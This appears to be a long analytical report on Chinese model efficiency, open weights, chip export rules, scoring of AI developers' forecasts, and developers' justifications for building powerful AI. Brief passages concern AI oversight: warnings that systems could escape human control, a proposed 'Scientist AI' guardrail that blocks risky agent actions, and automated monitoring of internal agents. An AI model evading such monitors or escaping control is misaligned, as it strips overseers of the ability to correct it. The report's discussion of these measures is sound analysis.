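DeepSeek and Moonshot mostly state their aims in reports on individual models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's goal was AGI, and that reaching it required new model designs that do more with limited resources. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) presents efficient processing of very long texts as a foundation for longer agent tasks and for online learning, in which a model learns as it works. In the same report, DeepSeek promised a simpler design, support for images and new ways to run only a small part of a model at a time. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (September 2026) reports progress on all three, and describes the next step as scaling architecture, pretraining and post-training together.

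Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026 under the slogan "Open Frontier Intelligence". According to genaiassembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, Moonshot argued in its technical report that open-weight developers had moved fast on reinforcement learning and test-time compute while their models stayed at around a trillion parameters.

The Chinese government's published targets are mainly about using AI. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 call for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, and for China to become an "intelligent economy and intelligent society" by 2035. A country could meet these targets with models well short of the frontier. To keep some AI abilities from spreading, the government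 proposed in October 2026 to ban exports of AI that generates malware and restrict exports of AI tools that help find software vulnerabilities.

### Mixture of experts

Chinese developers' best-known savings come from models that use only a small share of their parameters for each token. Most of a language model's parameters are in blocks that process each token separately. A mixture-of-experts model splits each of these blocks into many small networks, called experts. For every token, a component called a router scores the experts, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The router and the experts learn to divide the work during training, without anyone assigning the experts subjects such as law or chemistry.

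The number of parameters active for each token is

active = S + (k/N) × E,

where S counts the parameters that every token uses, E counts those in all the experts together, N is the number of experts in a block and k is the number the router picks. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) takes K3's figures from its published configuration: 2.8 trillion parameters in total, 104 billion active, and 16 of 896 experts per token. If the experts are all the same size, E is about 2,745 billion and S about 55 billion:

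55 + (16/896) × 2,745 = 55 + 49 = 104 billion.

Each active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so K3 needs roughly 208 billion operations for each token. A model of the same size that used all its parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as many. The same calculation works for other Chinese models, with the figures for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba's flagship of November 2026, coming from Mint's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max AI model*:

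| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Share active | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 4.6% | 26 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% | 98 billion |
| Qwen4-Max | 2.4 trillion | 71 billion | 3.0% | 142 billion |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% | 208 billion |

The design saves computation but not memory, because the next token may need any of the experts. K3's files take up about 1.56 terabytes. A cloud company can spread the cost of that memory over thousands of users, whose tokens together use all the experts, but someone running the model alone pays for memory that is mostly idle.

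### Attention over long texts

The figures in the table exclude the computation for attention, which depends on the length of the text. For a text of n tokens, a standard transformer makes about n²/2 comparisons between tokens in each layer. Sparse attention compares each token with only a limited number of earlier ones, such as 1,000. Linear attention replaces the comparisons with a fixed-size memory that the model updates once per token.

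| Length of text | Standard: comparisons | Sparse: comparisons | Linear: memory updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens | 50 million | 10 million | 10,000 |
| 100,000 tokens | 5 billion | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 1 million tokens | 500 billion | 1 billion | 1 million |

A memory update takes more computation than a comparison, so the growth down each column matters more than the differences across a row. Processing ten times as much text takes a hundred times as much computation with standard attention and ten times as much with the other two methods.

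Sparse attention must first select which tokens to read. DeepSeek-V4 merges each group of neighbouring tokens into one compressed entry. A small, low-precision part of the model scores the entries, and the main attention then reads only the highest-scoring ones and the most recent tokens, which are left uncompressed. If each entry covered four tokens, the last token of a million-token text would need 250,000 low-precision scores and perhaps 1,000 full comparisons, instead of a million full comparisons. The scoring work still grows with the square of the text's length, but it takes much less computation than full attention.

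K3 uses linear attention in 69 of its 93 layers and full attention in the other 24. The linear layers' fixed-size memory loses exact details, as the memory in Google's Titans did, but the full-attention layers let the model look them up. The computation in those 24 layers still grows with the square of the text's length, so on very long texts K3's attention should need about a quarter of the computation it would with full attention in every layer.

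Models also store the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. This cache grows with the length of the text and fills up expensive memory. It matters most for agents, which read far more than they write and repeatedly return to the same files.

### Measured savings

With a million tokens of context, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that DeepSeek's 2025 model, V3.2, needs, although V4-Pro has more active parameters. V4-Flash needs 10% of V3.2's computation per token and 7% of its cache.

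V4.1-Flash goes further, in that lengthening its context from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter. Its main cache takes up 890 bytes per token, or 0.89 gigabytes for a million tokens. At the rate of DeepSeek's first model, a million tokens would take up 389 gigabytes. V4.1-Flash also uses only 8 billion parameters per token when reading, compared with 16 billion when writing, because it skips much of the computation in the upper half of the network for most of the tokens it reads.

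These savings reduced performance only slightly on many tests. V4.1-Flash scored 90.6% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of work at a command line, just ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 at 89.1%. On the newer and harder Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 31.2%, well behind Opus 5 at 51.8%. DeepSeek attributes the gap to expert knowledge, which a small model has less room to store. DeepSeek also claims that the model can complete over 95% of real-world tasks, but this is hard to assess without knowing which tasks it counted.

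Other companies report savings in training and in use. In September 2025 Alibaba said it had trained Qwen3-Max 30% more efficiently than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max, its largest and most capable AI model to date*. Moonshot says K3 scales about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation, which came out a year earlier. That is slightly below the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms that Genewein and colleagues assume for the field.

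Alibaba reports that the average task on its own Work360 benchmark costs $1.67 with Qwen4-Max, down from $4.43 with its predecessor. The new model uses 35% fewer tokens, but that accounts for only part of the drop, so the cost per token must also have fallen by about 42%. The lower cost per token could be due to a price cut as easily as a better design.

Efficiency alone won't let Chinese developers catch up with American ones. DeepSeek and Moonshot publish their methods, so a company with ten times as many chips can use them too.

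### Why companies release weights, and why they hold back

Wu wants Qwen to be the "Android of the AI era", according to TechNode's *Alibaba pitches Qwen as Android of the AI era* (2025). Google gives Android away and earns money from the services that run on it. Alibaba could likewise give Qwen away and earn money from its cloud business. Wu expects only five or six cloud platforms to dominate worldwide. Liang has argued that keeping a model closed protects a company's lead only briefly.

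Users have their own reasons to want a model's weights, such as being able to run it offline. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives the example of farmers in East Africa who diagnose cassava disease with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. Mozilla campaigns for open models, so it has an interest in the argument, but a company that controls access to a model can't easily serve people who are offline.

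The commercial objection to open models is that widespread use doesn't pay for the next model. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, eight of the ten most used models in August 2026 had open weights. But closed providers took 96% of the revenue there between May and September 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The two figures are a year apart, so the split may have changed. According to Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the long-term future of open models depends more on economics than on ability, since revenue attracts the investment for better ones.

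*Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports that K3's licence places commercial obligations on larger businesses that sell access to the model. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max on 16 November 2026 without its weights and promised to release smaller Qwen4 models. This largely continues its earlier practice, since it also kept Qwen3-Max closed in September 2025, the month of Wu's Android comparison. Alibaba has been giving away smaller models and selling access to a flagship, much as Meta now does.

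The safety objection to publishing a model's weights is that the developer can't recall them, monitor their use or update their safeguards. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report of an open-weight model turning published security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates.

Moonshot tried to reduce this risk before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the training text and the reinforcement-learning tasks but kept general programming. On Moonshot's internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The removal doubled the failure rate. But K3.1 Pro's predecessor had scored only 33%, as The Next Web reported in October 2026, so the new model kept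 about five-sixths of the unfiltered version's improvement. General programming skill evidently carries over to hacking. Anyone who downloads the weights could also train the model on the missing material.

Moonshot says it aims not to release the weights of any model with greater cyber capability than all existing models, including closed ones. This limit is looser than it sounds because it rises whenever a closed model gets better at hacking. Moonshot also argues that open weights help defenders, especially organisations with old software that gets little attention from security researchers.

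### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days each open-weight model trails the first public closed model that scored at least as well on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index. Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. The lag grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears, so by 3 December it was 93 days. K3.1 Pro scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

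Other measures give a somewhat larger gap. Epoch AI reports that the best open-weight models have trailed by an average of four months, or 8 points, on the Epoch Capabilities Index since January 2026. Mozilla estimates a gap of 4.4 months based on METR's time horizons. In July the UK's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

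A shorter lag may not mean a smaller difference in ability, because the frontier is also moving faster. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, a model four months behind can handle tasks less than half as long as the leader can. The gap also depends on the skill. K3 came close to the leaders on popular benchmarks but scored far behind them in an independent British cybersecurity test, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). All of these comparisons leave out unreleased models.

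### The limit on rented chips

Chinese companies got around the ban on buying advanced chips by renting time on them in other countries, such as Malaysia and Singapore, as The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 targets this practice by requiring suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that gives a company headquartered in China access to more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

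That isn't much for training a frontier model. Training takes about six operations per active parameter for every token. DeepSeek-V4-Pro learned from 33 trillion tokens, so its pretraining needed at least

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations.

At a realistic 400 trillion operations a second each, 750 H100s would take about a year. The threshold applies to a single data centre or a group of linked ones, so a Chinese company could perhaps rent smaller amounts of computing power in several unlinked data centres. That would help it serve users but not do one large training run.

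Under the rule, US officials will review licence applications case by case, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), and data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence. Chinese developers are also preparing to use domestic chips. DeepSeek has tested part of its V4 software on Huawei's Ascend processors as well as Nvidia's, and Alibaba designs its own chips.

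Moonshot was short of computing power even before the rule and had to pause new subscriptions after K3's launch. The Business Times reported in November 2026, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas Nvidia chips. On Raschka's measure, a model that starts 64 days behind would be about 14 months behind after a year without a successor. Another open-weight developer could release a better model in the meantime, but Moonshot's Chinese rivals face the same rule.

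## How developers' earlier forecasts turned out

Most of the dates in developers' plans are still in the future, but some older ones have passed. Company leaders have usually predicted dates that were too early, but OpenAI expected AI to make important discoveries much later than it did.

| Forecast | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2025 | Missed |
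| Altman, January 2025: the first agents may "join the workforce" and change companies' output | 2025 | Agents came on time, most of their effect later |
| Altman, January 2025: AGI will probably arrive in this presidential term | January 2029 | Open |
| Anthropic, March 2025: "powerful AI" | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open, partly met |
| Amodei, March 2025: AI writes 90% of code | June to September 2025 | Missed on most readings |
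| OpenAI, November 2025: very small discoveries in 2026, more significant ones from 2028 | 2026 and 2028 | Far too cautious |
| Hassabis, January 2026: AGI in five to ten years | 2031 to 2036 | Open |
| Amodei, January 2026: models may do most or all of a software engineer's work | July 2026 to January 2027 | Open, looks unlikely |

### Whose code, and which code

In a talk on 10 March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" within three to six months, and that in twelve months it "may" be writing essentially all of it (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025). He didn't say whose code he meant. Fortune (2025) took him to mean all code produced anywhere, and one of its captions changed "may" to "will".

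Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* checked the forecast a little over seven months later, charitably applying it only to Anthropic. Even then, the answer depended on whether "code" included scripts that programmers run once and throw away, or only what they merge into a shared codebase.

| Reading of the forecast | Autumn 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All professional programming | Missed by the widest margin | No reliable figure |
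| Merged code, all of Anthropic | Missed, at roughly 50% | More than 80% |
| Merged code, some Anthropic teams | Met by a minority of teams | Met |
| All useful code at Anthropic, including scripts | Closer to 90% than to 50% | 90% or more, according to the company's leaders |

Amodei has shifted between these readings. In September 2025 he said that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90%" of Anthropic's code. He later told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that his forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, then added that this applied to many teams but "not uniformly". In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, put the company-wide share at "pretty much 100%", according to Fortune (2026). Four months later, Anthropic measured the share at a little over 80%.

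Anthropic explains most of that difference in a footnote. The leaders' figures include scripts and experimental code, while the measured figure covers only merged lines. The measured figure is also conservative, because Anthropic can't trace all of Claude's work and other software, rather than people, produced some of the remaining lines. The merged share may therefore have reached 90% by May 2026, eight to eleven months later than forecast.

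Redwood Research also estimated how much the miss should count against Amodei as a forecaster. It interpreted his words as giving a 65% chance of success within six months, and so a 35% chance of failure. It estimated that its own more sceptical view had given the actual outcome slightly more than twice the probability that Amodei had, an advantage of a little over one "bit". That is a modest reason to trust the sceptic more, and a strong case would require several such misses.

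Meeting the forecast would also have raised productivity less than it might seem. Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code that is worth little.

### Dates for agents and AGI

Altman (2025) also wrote in *Reflections* that agents "may" join the workforce that year, so his forecast could not strictly be wrong. Agents did go on sale in 2025, but there is little sign that they changed companies' output much that year. Even at OpenAI, most researchers made little use of them until 2026, so the effect came about a year late and then grew very fast.

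Altman said in a Bloomberg interview, quoted by VentureBeat (2025), that AGI would probably arrive "during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. OpenAI's definition of AGI is loose enough that people could still disagree afterwards about whether the forecast came true.

In March 2024, Musk expected AI to be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. At Davos in January 2026, he said this might happen by the end of 2026, and by the end of 2027 at the latest. That last deadline was 23 months away, compared with 21 months for the one he set in 2024.

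Hassabis's forecast has also moved back, though he has been more cautious. He put AGI five to ten years away in March 2025 and gave the same range in January 2026, which moved the window back by ten months. His co-founder Shane Legg has been unusually consistent. At the end of 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was leaving his estimate for human-level AI unchanged, centred on 2028. He still gives even odds for that year, now for a "minimal" form of AGI. Outsiders can check a fixed year more easily than "five to ten years", which a forecaster can repeat indefinitely.

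The date Anthropic forecast for powerful AI is close. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic sent the White House its recommendations for AI policy (Anthropic, 2025), and wrote in a summary that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. Four days later, Amodei was less definite. He said he was 70% to 80% confident that similar abilities would arrive in two, three or "maybe four" years, which would be between March 2027 and March 2029. By January 2026, he had published *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, 2026), which put powerful AI as little as one to two years away. Dagens' *‘Country of geniuses in a data center’* also reported this range. The company's date has therefore slipped by perhaps half a year.

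The summary lists four properties of powerful AI, and current models meet them unevenly:

- **Nobel-level ability in most disciplines.** The best evidence is in mathematics. As Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #196*, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, and Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Nothing comparable has happened in most other fields.
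- **Use of any interface a person has for digital work.** Agents already operate browsers, command lines and ordinary programs.
- **Independent work for hours, days or weeks.** Agents can keep working for days, but they still fail at many office tasks that take a person half a day.
- **Control of laboratory equipment, robots and factories.** This is the weakest of the four, since general-purpose robots still struggle to pick up unfamiliar objects.

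OpenAI provides the best example of a developer being too cautious. In *AI progress and recommendations*, from November 2025, the company expected AI to make very small discoveries in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own model solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, more than a year before 2028.

Amodei told Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that progress had gone roughly as he expected, with "plus or minus a year or two here and there", though he might not have predicted the direction code took. By September he thought progress had become "drastically faster" since the summer, according to NDTV's *What Dario Amodei, Sam Altman, Elon Musk Have Said About AI 'Doom'*. An error of a year or two is minor in a forecast about the 2030s but several times longer than the three to six months he allowed in his forecast for code.

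### Benjamin Todd's scoring

A broader comparison comes from Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. In October he compared 18 months of progress with what company leaders, AI experts, the public and superforecasters had expected. Superforecasters are people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events. Todd scored his own forecasts too, some of which he had made for a panel described in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). For each question he compared the typical forecast with the result:

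| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at an 80% success rate | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with help from AI | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
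| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, asked in December 2024: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were more optimistic than most but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Experts did better but also underestimated it. In November 2025 the expert panel gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, and this happened less than a year later. Company leaders were the only group that mostly overestimated progress, and they did so slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected in six months took six to 18 months.

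He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. When a score doubles from 2% to 4%, the next comparable step may be from 10% to 20%, but he tended to expect something like 10% to 12%.

Todd's rule is less helpful for more distant dates because it can be read in two ways, and eighteen months of data are not enough to tell which is right. OpenAI announced its March 2028 target for an automated researcher 29 months in advance. The system could arrive as late as January 2033 if developments take up to three times as long as leaders forecast, but it should arrive by March 2029 if they run up to a year late.

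### Why another scorecard looks much worse

In September, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled forecasts. The successful forecast was of a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The four misses were Amodei's forecast about code, Altman's about agents, Musk's about AI smarter than any human, and a 2016 forecast about radiologists.

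Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of forecasts. The site records the "loudest" public predictions, which tend to be the most extreme, and scores them only on whether they came true on time. A prediction that came true three months late counts the same as one that came true 30 years late, and predictions that underestimate progress rarely make headlines. There are also only five forecasts. Even if they were a random sample, one success in five would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 72%.

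Todd's comparison has its own selection problem, since many of his questions concern the test scores and sales figures that have grown fastest. The questions also aren't independent, because most of the results in the table reflect the continuation of the faster trend after 2024. If that trend had stopped in mid-2025, the superforecasters might have looked more accurate than the company leaders. Forecasting well during 18 months of acceleration is limited evidence that someone could predict a slowdown.

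Benchmarks are also easier to forecast and score than the work they are meant to represent. Models have reached 94% on FrontierMath but still fall short of Epoch AI's standard for an employee. A forecaster could have predicted that score correctly and still been wrong to conclude that AI would soon do most office work.

### Dates a company controls

A developer can do a lot to make some of its forecasts come true. OpenAI set the date for its AI research intern, defined what would count as one, and announced that it had succeeded. Anthropic could raise the share of its code that Claude writes by telling staff to use Claude for everything. Amodei said in his March 2025 talk that Anthropic's models might reach the company's third safety level that year. In May, Anthropic applied the matching safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had established that the model needed them.

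Such dates help predict what a company will announce and deserve more trust than its dates for AGI, but the company can postpone them. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models and moved early training of its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The delay makes Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 harder to meet, regardless of what is technically possible.

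Forecasts about jobs, growth or medicine depend on many people whom no developer controls. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, expected computers to read scans better than people within five years and radiologists to disappear as a profession. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) quotes him explaining that the profession survived because cheaper scans led hospitals to do more of them. If AI halves the time a radiologist spends on each scan and hospitals do twice as many, they need as many radiologists as before. Hinton had also based his idea of the job on one former student who only read scans and never talked to people.

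In January 2026, Amodei said that models might do most or all of what software engineers do within six to twelve months. Dagens reported this as AI replacing the engineers, which is a different claim. Amodei's forecast looks unlikely to come true by January 2027, since in August Claude led only about a quarter of the research and development at Anthropic. Whether AI replaces engineers also depends on how much more software people want once it becomes cheap.

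In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania separates forecasts that AI will improve quickly, which have been right, from forecasts that it will transform the world, which growth and employment figures don't yet support. Todd agrees that AI hasn't had large effects on growth or employment, which is what most forecasters expected. The accuracy of forecasts about AI's improvement is therefore only limited evidence that it will transform the world.

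### Why companies lean towards early dates

Developers need enormous amounts of money, and the promise of AGI helps them raise it. Suppose investors think a company will be worth $5 trillion if it builds AGI by 2030 and $200 billion otherwise. If they put the chance at 10%, the company is worth $680 billion today. If a confident forecast raises their estimate to 20%, the value rises to $1.16 trillion, although nothing about the company's models has changed. Pontus Wärnestål, a researcher at Halmstad University in Sweden, similarly says in Realtid's *AI-forskaren* that loading a product with future value raises the valuation. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, the critic Marcus complains that developers have grown very wealthy on a promise of AGI that they haven't kept.

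Developers address their forecasts to governments as well as investors. Anthropic gave its date for powerful AI in a document that asked the US government for stricter export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power by 2027, and both requests sound more urgent if the date is close. Early dates can also be sincere. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to found or join an AI company, so these companies' leaders would probably be more optimistic than average even if they gained nothing from giving early dates.

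These incentives may affect how companies report results even more than how they make forecasts. Redwood Research was more troubled by Amodei calling his forecast about code "absolutely true" than by the forecast itself, because Anthropic wants the public to trust what it says about risk. Redwood still praised him for making a forecast that outsiders could check, since company leaders could avoid such criticism by never giving a number.

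Investors don't always reward speed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic's shares rose on the news of its November delay. Sceptics also have reputations to protect. When Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AI's rapid progress in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Most of the researchers and superforecasters in Todd's comparison had far less money at stake than company leaders, but their errors were larger.

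## The reasons developers give and the objections to them

Anthropic and OpenAI warn that the systems they are building could escape human control, yet both keep building them. Their leaders mainly give five reasons: AI's benefits will be enormous, others will build it anyway, safety research needs frontier models, people will need AI's help to align stronger AI, and wide access will stop a few people from holding all the power. Most of these reasons have some merit, but they tend to support a more cautious course than the companies are taking.

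### Medicine, science and prosperity

The fullest case for the benefits comes from Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He predicts that powerful AI would fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years. He reasons as follows:

1. About one major discovery a year, often a tool such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of all progress in biology.
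2. Talent limits how often these discoveries happen. A few researchers make most of them, and many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took about 25 years to realise that it could edit genes.
3. Powerful AI would act as a huge number of talented biologists, who would design experiments and run them through people or laboratory robots.
4. Major discoveries would therefore come at least ten times as often.

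Amodei doubts that AI could deliver a century of progress in one year, because cells would still grow at their own speed. His tenfold figure relies on running many projects at once. But if a typical discovery needs five years of experiments that nobody can shorten, the extra discoveries start to arrive only in year six. A ten-year period would then bring about 50 years' worth of them, and a five-year period hardly any. Projects can also run side by side only if they don't need each other's results. Partly from his own experience as a biologist, Amodei thinks many discoveries, and perhaps most, are independent in this way.

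New drugs also need approval. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei writes that this usually takes seven to eight years. He argues that it can be faster, because very effective drugs need smaller trials and regulators approved COVID vaccines in nine months. But a vaccine trial can finish quickly when many people are catching the disease. To test a drug that prevents Alzheimer's, researchers have to wait years to see who develops the disease, unless they find a reliable early sign of it.

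Amodei is less confident that AI can end poverty, because corruption and weak institutions are harder to fix with intelligence. His "dream scenario" for poor countries is growth of 20% a year, twice what the fastest-growing East Asian economies achieved. At that rate, income per person in sub-Saharan Africa, now about $2,000 a year, would reach about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, close to China's level today.

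### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this timetable in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. After models improve, companies still have to build useful products, and customers have to reorganise their work around them. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and retrained the workers, which took about 40 years.

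Altman and Pachocki also compare AI to electricity in OpenAI's June 2026 plan, which describes electricity reaching rural American towns in the 1920s. Thomas Edison had opened his first power station in New York about 40 years earlier, in 1882, so the comparison fits Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable better than OpenAI's.

One reply is that AI can do some of the reorganising itself, for example by writing the software that connects it to a hospital's records. People have also taken up chatbots much faster than they took up electricity. But a hospital still has to decide who is liable for a wrong diagnosis. AI has also had little visible effect on economic growth or employment so far, and its most famous successes are in mathematics, where results don't depend on factories, clinical trials or permits.

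Narayanan and Kapoor expect the dangers to arrive slowly too, because people will be reluctant to hand important decisions to systems they don't trust. If this is right, it matters much less who builds powerful AI first. AI research is the hardest case for their view, because Anthropic and OpenAI can use a new model in their own research within days, without waiting for customers or regulators.

### Benefits without agents

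Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, thinks people could have most of the scientific benefits without building autonomous agents. In a 2025 paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, he and his colleagues propose a "Scientist AI" that explains and predicts but has no goals and takes no actions. He founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

The design has two parts. One proposes theories that could explain the data and estimates how probable each theory is. The other answers questions by averaging over the theories:

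P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory).

A Scientist AI would treat human writing as evidence to explain and would not try to imitate it. If an article says that a drug is safe, one theory might be that the drug is safe and another that its manufacturer paid for the article.

The averaging makes the system cautious, which is useful for checking other AIs. Suppose an agent wants to change the software that controls a power grid. A theory with a probability of 90% puts the risk of a blackout at 0.1%, and a theory with a probability of 10% puts it at 30%. The average is

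0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30% ≈ 3.1%.

If the operator allows a risk of at most 1%, the Scientist AI blocks the change. A system that relied only on the most probable theory would approve it.

As a research tool, a Scientist AI could suggest drugs and design experiments for people to carry out. That would provide some of the benefits Amodei describes, but his tenfold speed-up depends on AI running the whole research process. Customers also pay for agents that finish tasks. Averaging over many theories could take a lot of computing power, and none of today's leading models is a Scientist AI. One would also be fairly easy to turn into an agent. A program could query it for the action that would best achieve a goal, take that action, and repeat.

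A Scientist AI has a better chance as a guardrail, because it wouldn't have to compete with agents for customers. Anthropic already has an automated monitor check every action its internal agents take. But a guardrail has to predict the consequences of an agent's actions, so it would have to improve along with the agents.

### If others will build it anyway

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that the recipe is simple, so if one company held back, others would build powerful AI nearly as fast, and that if every democracy held back, authoritarian countries would continue. He concludes that it is better for careful companies in democracies to lead.

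This argument needs more than the premise that someone will build powerful AI. The careful company also has to be safer than its rivals, and its entry must not make the race much more dangerous. If it joins, the overall risk of catastrophe is

risk = q × c + (1 − q) × r,

where q is its chance of getting there first, c is the risk if it does, and r is the risk if a rival does. The table uses invented numbers and gives the careful company an even chance of winning:

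| Effect of joining | Risk if it stays out | Its own risk, c | Rivals' risk, r | Risk if it joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals carry on as before | 20% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Rivals copy its safeguards | 20% | 10% | 14% | 12% |
| Everyone cuts testing to keep up | 20% | 16% | 28% | 22% |
| AI becomes certain, when rivals alone had a 50% chance of building it | 10% | 10% | 20% | 15% |

Joining lowers the risk in the first two cases and raises it in the last two. The result also depends on how likely the careful company is to win. In the first case, joining would do harm only if it raised rivals' risk above 30%. If the company had only a 10% chance of winning, a rise to just over 21% would be enough to make joining harmful. The argument is therefore strongest for a company near the front, which gives even a careful company a reason to race.

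Amodei believes that Anthropic is in the second case. He calls its strategy a "race to the top", in which a responsible company shows what is possible and raises standards for the industry. In a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, which thezvi reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he says this works much better when the company is at the frontier. He lists choices that cost Anthropic money, such as supporting California's AI transparency law and keeping its Mythos-class models from general release between February and June 2026 while selected partners used them to strengthen their cyberdefences.

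Evidence also supports the third case. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, resigned in September 2026 and said the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. The argument has also led to new competitors. OpenAI's founders wanted a counterweight to Google, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly over safety.

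The fourth case is harder to judge. Followers would probably build the same systems eventually, but they learn from the leaders' published methods and can train on the outputs of the leaders' models. So the leaders are partly responsible for how quickly others could do so.

Amodei applies similar reasoning to countries. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He wants democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, which would give democracies a few years' lead that they could use to build AI more carefully. But a country facing permanent defeat might cut its own safety testing to catch up. The lead also helps only if democracies use it to be careful, but companies within them are racing each other too.

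*Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that Amodei rejects doomerism about misaligned AI but seems to accept it about slowing AI development. Anthropic and OpenAI have since supported coordinated limits on the pace of development, which would be pointless if slowing down were impossible.

### Anthropic's pause commitment and its critics

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed not to train or release models above certain risk levels without the required safeguards. This could have forced it to pause while its rivals continued, as Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) explains. Anthropic removed the commitment in February 2026. It now publishes safety goals and grades its own progress towards them, according to Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*.

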